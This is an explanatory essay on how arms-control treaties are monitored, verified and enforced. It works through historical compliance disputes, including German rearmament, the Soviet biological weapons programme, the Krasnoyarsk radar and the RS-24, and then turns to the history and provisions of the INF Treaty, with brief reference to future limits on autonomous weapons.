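# Arms-control compliance, the collapse of the INF Treaty, and the prospects for a treaty on autonomous weapons

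## How arms-control treaties are checked and enforced

In arms control, states agree to limit, reduce or ban particular weapons. Most such agreements are treaties, and no court or police force exists to make governments comply with them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It ended in 2019, after the US government concluded that Russia had built a banned missile and Russia denied it. Governments now face a related problem with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some states want binding limits on them, and any such limits will raise the same questions about how one state can tell that another is cheating and what it may do about it.

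### Four steps, and who takes them

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing with its weapons. Verification means using that information to assess whether the state is keeping a treaty. The judgement on compliance that follows is a separate step because different people make it. Enforcement is what the other parties do to stop, punish or offset a violation.

In a treaty between two states with no independent inspectorate, each party checks the other's compliance and decides for itself how to respond. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, describes four steps in this process. First, satellites, radars and inspectors gather raw data. Analysts then sort the data, compare sources and try to resolve ambiguities, though some always remain. Next, political leaders decide whether the evidence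 shows a violation and whether the violation matters. If they think it does, they can ask the other side to explain or correct its conduct, change their own forces to offset any advantage, or leave the treaty.

A treaty can be checked and enforced only if its text is precise enough to violate. The 2002 Moscow Treaty required the United States and Russia to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012, but it had no agreed definition of what to count and no limit before that date. The Congressional Research Service points out that until then neither side had anything to comply with or breach.

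The US–Russian treaties set up no independent organisation to collect data, settle disputes or enforce the rules (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*). Each government judges whether the other has complied, and a government accused of a violation can reach the opposite conclusion. Multilateral treaties sometimes divide the work differently. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), establish the facts, but a council of member states still judges whether a violation has occurred.

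### The tools of monitoring

National technical means are a state's own satellites and remote sensors, which it uses to watch others without entering their territory. These systems supply most of the information that verification needs, and the United States and Russia would run them even without treaties. A treaty adds a promise not to obstruct them. In the 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal forces from them, but they did not specify which activities would count as interference.

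Later treaties made satellite monitoring easier. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles had to look different from bombers that could not. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987; full text from the Arms Control Association) let either party, for up to three years, name a base for the other's longer-range mobile missiles. Within six hours, the owner had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters, roll out the missiles and leave them in view until twelve hours after the request.

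Satellites cannot see inside a building or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so from the 1980s treaties also required the parties to exchange lists of weapons and their locations, update them at fixed intervals, and give notice when a weapon was moved or sent to be destroyed. These lists give inspectors something to check against, because each item that they or the satellites find must match an entry.

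On-site inspections, in which one party's inspectors visit the other's facilities under agreed rules, test the list directly. Governments long resisted them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban would need. Inspections were routine by the time of New START, the US–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 18 short-notice visits a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but had to cover each one separately so that inspectors could still count them. In the treaty's first eleven months, the United States made 16 inspections and Russia 17, and the two exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

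All of these visits went to places on the list. A challenge inspection, which one state demands because of a specific suspicion about another, can go to an undeclared site. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, under which any party may request an inspection of any place under another party's jurisdiction or control. The OPCW's head must pass the request to the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the border. The council can stop the inspection by a three-quarter majority within 12 hours of receiving the request, but the accuser and the accused cannot vote. The host must give access relevant to the suspicion but may shield sensitive installations unrelated to chemical weapons.

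On paper, challenge inspections are about as strong as inspection gets, but according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments with suspicions have preferred ad hoc missions, especially in Syria. Preparations have also suffered. By May 2025, 51 states had still not designated points of entry for inspection teams, as the convention requires.

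The INF Treaty gave neither side such a broad right. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan who had led the US delegation at the start of the INF talks, explained why in an address to the National Press Club in December 1987. He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access on American soil. The address is preserved in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

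When monitoring turns up something odd, the parties need somewhere to discuss it. Each US–Russian nuclear treaty with verification provisions had a consultative commission. The INF Treaty's was the Special Verification Commission, which had to meet at either party's request to resolve compliance questions and agree on improvements to the treaty. It could not vote or impose a finding. Podvig and Woolf judge that such commissions handled most disputes well, since most were technical and an explanation or a change of procedure could settle them. When an accusation was serious, a commission could give the parties facts and possible compromises, but only their leaders could accept a compromise.

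### What the law allows after a breach

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the general rules. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the provisions as customary law. Article 60 defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Because the second definition depends on the importance of the provision, a small violation of a central ban can qualify even if it does not change the military balance.

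If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending it, in whole or in part. If the treaty has more parties, the others can end it because of a breach only if they all agree. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own obligations only if the treaty is of a kind in which one state's breach radically changes everyone's position, and disarmament treaties are the standard example. Article 60 makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, which still bind the other parties after one state breaches them.

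Terminating a treaty releases the parties from any further performance, while suspending it releases them only temporarily and forbids them to obstruct its resumption. A state that wants to do either must notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they reach none within twelve months, any of them can start conciliation. A state that learns of a breach and carries on as normal under the treaty can lose the right to invoke that breach as grounds for termination or suspension.

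Withdrawal does not require a breach. Under Article XV of the INF Treaty, either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to describe the events, but it did not have to prove anything or get anyone else's agreement. Under such a clause, a government that believes its treaty partner has cheated can accuse it of material breach, invoke its own supreme interests, or do both. Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on twelve months' notice.

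### How much cheating a treaty must be able to catch

No treaty is fully verifiable, so governments need a standard for how much verification is enough. In the 1970s US officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. A militarily significant violation was one large enough to change the military balance if unanswered. The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax, because the Soviet Union might break small provisions at will and the United States would suffer politically. It asked for "effective" verification, which was meant to cover lesser violations as well. In practice the two standards were much alike. Testifying for the INF Treaty in early 1988, Nitze told senators that it gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful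 force for any length of time without Washington seeing some sign of it.

Nitze did not deny that a few missiles might stay hidden. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988), a *Washington Times* report, gave the argument that a secret force would be costly and risky to keep and would grow steadily less reliable without flight tests, and that its owner could not train crews or maintain bases unnoticed. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading critic, instead challenged the Soviet declaration of 650 missiles, citing Defense Intelligence Agency data under which the Soviet Union might have up to 300 more. Nitze replied that the Soviet figures fell, on the whole, within the range of US estimates, the kind of independent check on which the value of any declaration depends.

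Inspectors who visit only some sites are more likely to find a large violation than a small one. Suppose that a treaty lists 100 declared sites, one of which hides a violation, and that inspectors visit 20 chosen at random each year (the INF Treaty's quota of short-notice inspections started at 20 a year and fell in stages to 10). They have a 20% chance of visiting the site with the violation in any one year and about a 49% chance of visiting it within three years (1 − 0.8³). If the violation is spread over five sites, they have about a 68% chance of reaching at least one of them in the first year. These figures assume that inspectors recognise the violation and that the host cannot move it before they arrive.

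Inspections of declared sites have no chance of finding a violation at a site that is not on the list, however many there are. Other intelligence has to identify the site, and inspectors then need a right to go there, such as through a challenge inspection.

Arms-control treaties also depend on whether a country can and will respond when it detects a violation. During the Cold War, many American analysts opposed the treaties because they thought Washington would lack the forces or the political will to respond even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating. Podvig and Woolf explain that, because there is no enforcement machinery, negotiators normally design US–Russian treaties to withstand a significant violation long enough for the other side to respond.

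### How common verification is

Most arms-control agreements have not included intrusive checks. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by strength of oversight. The largest group, nearly 40%, had no oversight. The others relied on consultation, states' own reports or verification by others. States made 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, more than in any other decade, and none in the 2000s.

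The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its categories are rough. Wan and colleagues define verified agreements as those that an independent body checks, but their examples include SALT, the INF Treaty and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. In all three, the two parties checked each other. The count of 17 is therefore better read as covering agreements with serious verification of any kind, not only those with independent inspectors. Only two verified agreements followed in the 2010s. One was New START, which expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals with no formal monitoring arrangement for the first time in decades.

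## Earlier violations and how they were handled

### German rearmament after the First World War

Strong inspection rights do not by themselves make a state comply with a treaty. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers, dissolved its General Staff and banned tanks, submarines, chemical weapons and military aircraft. It let Allied inspectors go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked.

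Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, reports 33,381 inspections between 1919 and 1927. About 400 Allied officers ran them, and Germany paid for them. The inspectors offered informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden weapons they helped find, and found 600 concealed gun barrels in one plant in Saxony. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines and more than 13,000 aircraft. An Allied threat in 1921 to occupy the Ruhr, the centre of German heavy industry, had sped up the destruction.

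France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations. The German authorities responded with passive resistance, and Allied inspections all but stopped for nearly two years. In the general inspection that followed, inspectors made more than 2,000 visits in five months and found Germany in compliance in 95% of cases. The Allies thought the other 5% serious enough to delay their withdrawal from the Rhineland, and in June 1925 they published their charges. According to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), the charges included obstruction, secret stocks of weapons and the military training of young people.

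The most important evasion took place in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go. *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes how the German army set up a flight school, a tank school and two chemical weapons sites there, partly with money it hid from its own government. All seven German aircraft manufacturers sent prototypes to the flight school at Lipetsk for testing, and nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there over the years.

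On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the collaboration, and the German government fell after a vote of no confidence. The Allies withdrew their inspectors anyway, by 1 February 1927. The commission's final report, written that January, concluded that Germany had "never had the intention of disarming". The governments that received it kept it secret until a Belgian senator had parts of it published in November 1933, as the newspaper report *Germany's Obligations* recorded.

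By then the Allies had chosen reconciliation. In the Locarno Pact of December 1925 they had agreed with Germany on its western borders, and a British member of the commission later said the inspectors were withdrawn in exchange for that agreement. Britain and France had also long disagreed about enforcement, because British officials suspected that France was using violations as a pretext to cripple Germany. After 1923 the commission could act only by unanimous vote, so British officers could block inspections that the French wanted.

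Historians differ on how much the cheating mattered. Tanner doubts that the illegally trained troops mattered much, because even fully mobilised they would not have matched the French army's active forces. He takes the secret weapons development more seriously, and Johnson thinks that Hitler could not have launched his wars without that development. By March 1935 Hitler no longer needed secrecy. That month he publicly announced an air force and conscription, according to Facing History & Ourselves' *Rearming Germany*. A year later he sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, and neither France nor Britain used force to stop him.

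### Iklé's question

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect violations of a proposed ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments were neglecting the harder problem of how to respond to a violation. He had already argued in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960), that the risk of detection will not deter a state tempted to cheat unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

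The article found most of the possible consequences weak. World opinion against a violator soon fades. Economic and political sanctions are hard to keep up, because the injured state often has other business with the violator that seems more promising than punishing a past violation. Locarno is a fair example. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) describes two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated.

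A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that undetected cheating is worth 10 points to a state and that its chance of being caught is 90%. If the other parties only restore the balance, the cheater expects to gain 1 point (0.1 × 10) and cannot lose, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If punishment were certain to follow detection, a punishment of just over 1.1 points would remove the incentive. But suppose the cheater believes that the others will act on only a quarter of the violations they detect and let it keep its gains the rest of the time. It then expects to get away with cheating 77.5% of the time, and deterring it would take a punishment of more than 34 points, even though the chance of detection is still 90%.

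Iklé argued that states that want a treaty kept must show in advance that they are ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race if someone breaks it. He doubted that democracies would manage this. Roberts points out that Iklé meant his title as a practical question and proposed a programme to deter evasion, though opponents of arms control have often quoted the title as if the question had no answer.

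### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Iklé's scheme starts with detection, and detecting the Soviet biological weapons programme took well over a decade. Britain had proposed a separate treaty banning biological weapons, and its draft prohibited research on them and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspections, a gap that some later treaties share.

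At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the aim was to use new genetic engineering techniques to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. The work took place at 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of agent in total within a year of an order.

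Western governments had grounds for suspicion. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility, and Western agencies alleged a violation of the convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused requests for an independent investigation, and the convention gave other states no way to inspect the site. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

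For some time after President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, US agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. They stopped in mid-1971, before the convention was signed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the campaign may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. In later testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

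The breakthrough came in late October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet research facility defected to Britain. In March 1990 Britain and the United States jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the programme, and between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it up to fifteen times. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew of the programme, but he denied it each time. At the time, Soviet officers habitually lied to the Politburo, and Gorbachev was losing control of the country.

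President Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who ran it in place. After further defections, the United States and Britain got Russia to sign a joint statement in September 1992 promising access to the defence ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The civilian side went better, because the United States and Europe paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to peaceful work, and foreigners could visit them to check. In 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders and that nobody abroad could tell whether offensive work continued there.

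### Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The biological case involved a real violation that went unproved for years. In the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, the evidence American officials cited turned out to be much weaker than it had looked.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its negotiators were concerned with how the explosive power of tested warheads affected the ability to strike first. Both countries observed the limit without ratifying the treaty. Press reports then described Soviet tests with estimated yields well above 150 kilotons. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the Carter administration of withholding the facts about them.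 That year the Reagan administration declared that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the limit.

The charge depended on seismology. Analysts estimate the yield of an underground explosion from the seismic magnitude that distant stations record, usually with the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants calculated from explosions of known yield. The United States had published enough of its own yields to calibrate the formula for its Nevada test site, but it had no such figures for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan.

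Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, explained how this misled people. The crust and upper mantle beneath Nevada weaken fast compression waves (P waves) more than those beneath Kazakhstan do. The same bomb therefore registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, so applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test overestimates its yield.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a modest difference in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. Suppose *b* is 0.75 and the geology adds 0.3 to the magnitude of a Soviet test. The uncorrected estimate is then too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 377. Evernden and Marsh concluded that such errors led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. Other work supported this conclusion. After correction for geology, the seven largest Soviet tests at the Kazakh site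 between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical estimated yields close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if weapons designers were working up to a ceiling.

None of these corrections came from a direct measurement that both governments had made. In 1987 American and Soviet negotiators agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, and in 1988 each side measured one of the other's tests at the test site. They used a cable buried close to the nuclear device, a method the former US ambassador Steven Pifer describes in The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*. The shock from the explosion crushes the cable as it spreads outward, and analysts can calculate the yield from the shock's speed and the properties of the local rock. Seismic stations recorded the same Soviet test, so analysts could compare its magnitude with the yield measured at the site.

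One measured explosion gave both sides a common reference point and a procedure they had tried out together, though it could not prove that every earlier test had been legal. On that basis they wrote new rules, which included seismic monitoring of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

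van der Vink and Paine, who studied the renegotiation, found that it changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. They also accused opponents of a complete test ban of exaggerating the uncertainty of seismic monitoring in order to keep testing. A government that dislikes a treaty can always present the remaining doubt as a fatal flaw. An accusation that does not stand up has a cost too. Roberts traces much of the later scepticism among American allies about US evidence to the Reagan administration's failure to convince them of another charge, that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

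### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A building's location is visible by satellite, whereas explosive yield has to be inferred. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each side to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, and forbade a defence of the whole national territory. A country preparing such a defence would need large radars in its interior to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them. Early-warning radars, which detect a missile attack at long range, are also large and can look similar. The treaty therefore required early-warning radars to be on the country's periphery and face outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over its territory.

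In the early 1980s American intelligence found a radar of this kind under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from any border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union wanted to cover the approaches from the northeast, and it chose the site to save money, since a permitted site such as Norilsk, in the Arctic, had a brutal climate and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff tipped the decision towards the inland site, according to two former Soviet arms-control experts, Savel'yev and Detinov, whose account Krepon (2019) draws on in *Krasnoyarsk*. Officials already had a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

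The United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983 and made the charge public the following year. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the violation had much military significance. The radar was poorly suited to guiding interceptors and would not have required any American countermeasure. The violation did give fair reason to question whether Moscow took its other treaties seriously. It was also useful to the Reagan administration, which had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defending American territory against missiles, which the ABM Treaty prohibited.

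Prominent American supporters of arms control, including George Kennan and Robert McNamara, also publicly rejected the Soviet explanation, so the charge was not only a product of Reagan's politics.

Moscow said in its defense that the radar tracked satellites, and it offered a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in that counter-charge, but Moscow never persuaded the United States to drop its complaint in exchange for Moscow dropping its own.

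In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar could not manage a missile defence, contrary to the more alarming American interpretation. They also confirmed that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty. The Soviet excuse was that the radar tracked satellites, but the visitors doubted that it would be much good at this, and Soviet representatives had to concede the point in the commission.

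Even so, the dispute went on for two more years. Moscow suggested freezing construction or converting the radar to another use, and Gorbachev proposed having an international staff run it. Washington insisted on demolition. Its strongest leverage was START, a treaty under negotiation that would cut long-range nuclear forces and that Gorbachev badly wanted. American officials reportedly told their Soviet counterparts that it would be hard to finish START, or to get it through the Senate, while the radar stood. The United States also stayed in the ABM Treaty despite the violation, so Moscow still had something to gain by returning to compliance.

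In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told US Secretary of State James Baker that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar and that its site had been chosen for convenience and to save money. He said the Soviet Union would dismantle it, and Gorbachev confirmed this in a letter to President Bush.

### The RS-24 and the red-painted section

A dispute over START arose in 2007, although neither government treated it as one. The treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, barred parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. It also required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones, so that a party could not evade the rule by renaming an old missile.

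Russia's warhead total was about to fall steeply because it was retiring its ageing multiple-warhead missiles, and the only long-range land-based missile it was producing, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead. In 2007 Russia flight-tested what was essentially a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

By the ordinary reading this was a violation, and Podvig and Woolf note that one could call it militarily significant, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have fielded. In that respect it mattered far more than the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States apparently decided not to pursue it. The treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission worked out a way for inspectors to tell the two missiles apart, although they had no observable functional difference. Russia would mark the launcher distinctively, with paint or something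 similar, and the RS-24's canister would have a removable front section painted red.

This was probably both sensible flexibility and a polite fiction. The marking let inspectors keep counting, which was much of the treaty's practical value to the United States, but it gave up the substance of the rule against adding warheads.

### Clear rules, shared facts and the wish to keep a treaty

| Case | Clarity of the rule | Shared facts | Did both sides want the treaty? | Outcome |
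|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Clear limits, but no definition of "war material" | No agreed starting inventory | No | Inspectors left with violations unresolved |
| Soviet biological weapons | Stockpiles clearly banned, research left out | Very few before the 1989 defection | Moscow signed while expanding its programme | Civilian sites opened, military laboratories stayed shut |
| Soviet nuclear tests | Clear number, disputed way of measuring it | Yes, after the 1988 measurements | Increasingly, from 1987 | Treaty in force in 1990 |
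| Krasnoyarsk radar | Clear | Largely, by 1987 | Yes, and both wanted START | Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it |
| RS-24 | Clear, but loosely applied | Yes | Yes | Agreed marking |

The clarity of the rule explains the least about why some cases succeeded and others failed. A tank school and a stockpile of anthrax were both clearly prohibited. Clear wording helped the accuser at Krasnoyarsk, where Washington could show the violation on a map, but the RS-24 dispute was settled because both governments were willing to interpret a clear rule generously.

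The parties agreed on the facts in all three of the cases that ended well, but not in the other two or in the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. Krasnoyarsk suggests that shared facts are not enough to settle a dispute, because the main facts were known in 1987 and the Soviet Union gave way only in 1989, when the radar was blocking START. Shared facts are also partly a result of goodwill. The Soviet Union let American scientists put a cable beside its bomb because it wanted the test treaty in force. Five cases therefore cannot show how much each factor contributed on its own.

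Even when a state's leaders want a treaty, the people who control its weapons may not. The German army largely hid its bases in the Soviet Union from its own civilian government. Yeltsin told Western leaders that he would end the biological weapons programme, but the officers who ran it kept their posts and their locked laboratories. In both cases, the other parties had a promise from the government but no reliable way to make the military keep it.

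## The INF Treaty and its inspections, 1979 to 2001

### The SS-20 and the agreement on zero

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its SS-4 and SS-5 missiles, which were inaccurate, carried one warhead each and took a long time to prepare for launch. The new SS-20 could carry three accurate warheads about 5,000 kilometres, and its mobile launcher could stay hidden until it was time to fire. From deep inside the Soviet Union it could reach most Western European capitals. SALT II classed a land-based missile as intercontinental only if its range exceeded 5,500 kilometres, and the SS-20 fell just short.

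Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, an account by American participants, recall that US officials did not find the Soviet SS-20 missile especially threatening, because American long-range missiles already countered it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in a 1977 speech that the missile was tilting the nuclear balance in Europe. His warning reflected an old European doubt that an American president would "trade New York for Bonn", as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) puts it. If Washington would not risk its own cities to defend Europe, the Soviet Union might be able to bully European governments without firing a weapon.

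NATO answered in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. The United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and in the meantime try to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. West Germany, the obvious place to base the Pershing II, refused to be the only host. American planners therefore mounted the Tomahawk, a sea-launched cruise missile, on a mobile ground launcher. Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands also agreed to accept these missiles.

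Formal talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel the deployments if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-4s, SS-5s and SS-20s. Most analysts thought Moscow would never accept this "zero-zero" proposal, and some of its supporters in Washington seem to have liked it for that reason. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit missiles only in Europe and to count American aircraft and British and French nuclear weapons against the US total. In 1982 Nitze and his Soviet counterpart privately sketched a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe, but neither government supported it. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany.

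The talks resumed in March 1985, and Gorbachev gave up Soviet demands one at a time. That October he stopped asking for compensation for British and French weapons. At the Reykjavik summit a year later he offered to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and in July 1987 he agreed to abolish them worldwide. The Soviet side also proposed abolishing missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Bohlen and colleagues credit both Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West and the American deployments. In their view, Soviet leaders preferred losing all their missiles to facing the Pershing II, which they may have believed could reach Moscow. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988.

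### What the treaty banned

Article I obliged each party to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles (more than 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometres) and shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres), and not to have any afterwards. Article VI banned producing or flight-testing such missiles and producing their stages or launchers, so a government could break the treaty years before it had a missile ready for use.

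Despite its name, the treaty regulated missiles rather than nuclear weapons. During ratification in 1988, the two sides made clear that the ban covered missiles with nuclear, conventional or "exotic" warheads, according to *INF Treaty*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The parties did not have to destroy any nuclear warheads. Before destroying a missile, a party could remove the warhead and guidance system and use them in weapons that the treaty allowed.

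The ban applied only to ground-launched missiles, so a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres was legal if a ship, submarine or aircraft carried it. One missile design could therefore be legal or illegal depending on its launcher, and the United States had to destroy its land-based Tomahawks but could keep those at sea. The exclusion suited the United States, which had refused throughout the talks to accept limits on its aircraft.

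Article VII also exempted missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects in the air or in space. It let each party launch intermediate-range rockets as boosters for research, as long as they used different stages from the banned missiles and flew from fixed launchers at declared research sites. Each side could have up to 35 of these launchers, and inspectors had no right to visit the sites.

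### Two ways of measuring range

Ballistic missiles burn their engines briefly and then coast along an arc, while cruise missiles fly under power for most of the way. Article VII measured their ranges differently, according to the treaty text published by the Arms Control Association. For a new ballistic missile, range meant the longest distance to which its owner had tested it. For a new cruise missile, it meant the greatest distance the missile could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along its flight path over the earth's surface.

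The INF Treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the farthest it had been tested, and a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly. A missile able to fly 2,000 kilometres but never tested beyond 450 was therefore legal if it was ballistic and illegal if it was a cruise missile.

The cruise missile rule stopped a party from using short tests to hide a long-range weapon, but it made violations harder to prove. The Congressional Research Service notes that a cruise missile can turn in flight or stop well short of its limit, and that its maximum range varies with altitude and route. One observed flight is rarely enough to establish that range, so analysts must also estimate the missile's weight and fuel capacity, which its owner already knows. The treaty's articles do not define "standard design mode" either, so two governments could calculate different ranges for the same missile.

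During the 1988 ratification hearings, US senators noticed a loophole in the rule for ballistic missiles. They asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile like the SS-20, test it once beyond 5,500 kilometres and then test it at intermediate ranges. Maynard Glitman, who had led the US delegation from 1985, agreed that the treaty would not cover such a missile. The State Department later narrowed his answer, writing in a letter that the missile could still count as intermediate-range in its heavier form if the long flight had used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads. The letter did not indicate whether Moscow agreed.

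This loophole was less serious than it looked. Frank Carlucci, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the Soviet Union could in any case aim its existing long-range missiles at Europe. The treaty did not cover those missiles.

The range rules did not apply to missiles that Article III listed by name, including the Soviet SS-23. Soviet negotiators had long maintained that the SS-23 could not fly 500 kilometres, and they agreed to include it only late in the talks, at American insistence. According to NTI, the decision was later controversial in the Soviet Union because, by the Soviet account, the missile had never flown that far in a test. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s.

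### Types, launchers and the exception for tests

Inspectors could not test the range of every missile, so the treaty applied its limits to whole types. Under Article VII, if one ground-launched missile had a prohibited range, all missiles of that type were treated as prohibited. Likewise, if a launcher had contained or fired a particular type of ground-launched missile, all launchers of the same type counted as launchers for that missile. A party could not keep some of those launchers by promising to use them for something else.

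Under these rules, a government that admitted to one prohibited test would have to scrap every missile and launcher of that type, which gave it a strong reason to deny a violation. The articles also listed the existing types by name without giving a test for when a modified missile or launcher became a new type. START had such a test, though the parties applied it loosely to the RS-24.

Article VII(11) made an exception for sea- and air-launched missiles, which their developers might want to test from land. A cruise missile launched from the ground did not count as ground-launched if it met these conditions:

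- its owner did not intend it for use from the ground;
- the launch took place at a test site;
- the launcher was fixed and served only for tests;
- other parties could distinguish that launcher from the kind used for ground-launched cruise missiles.

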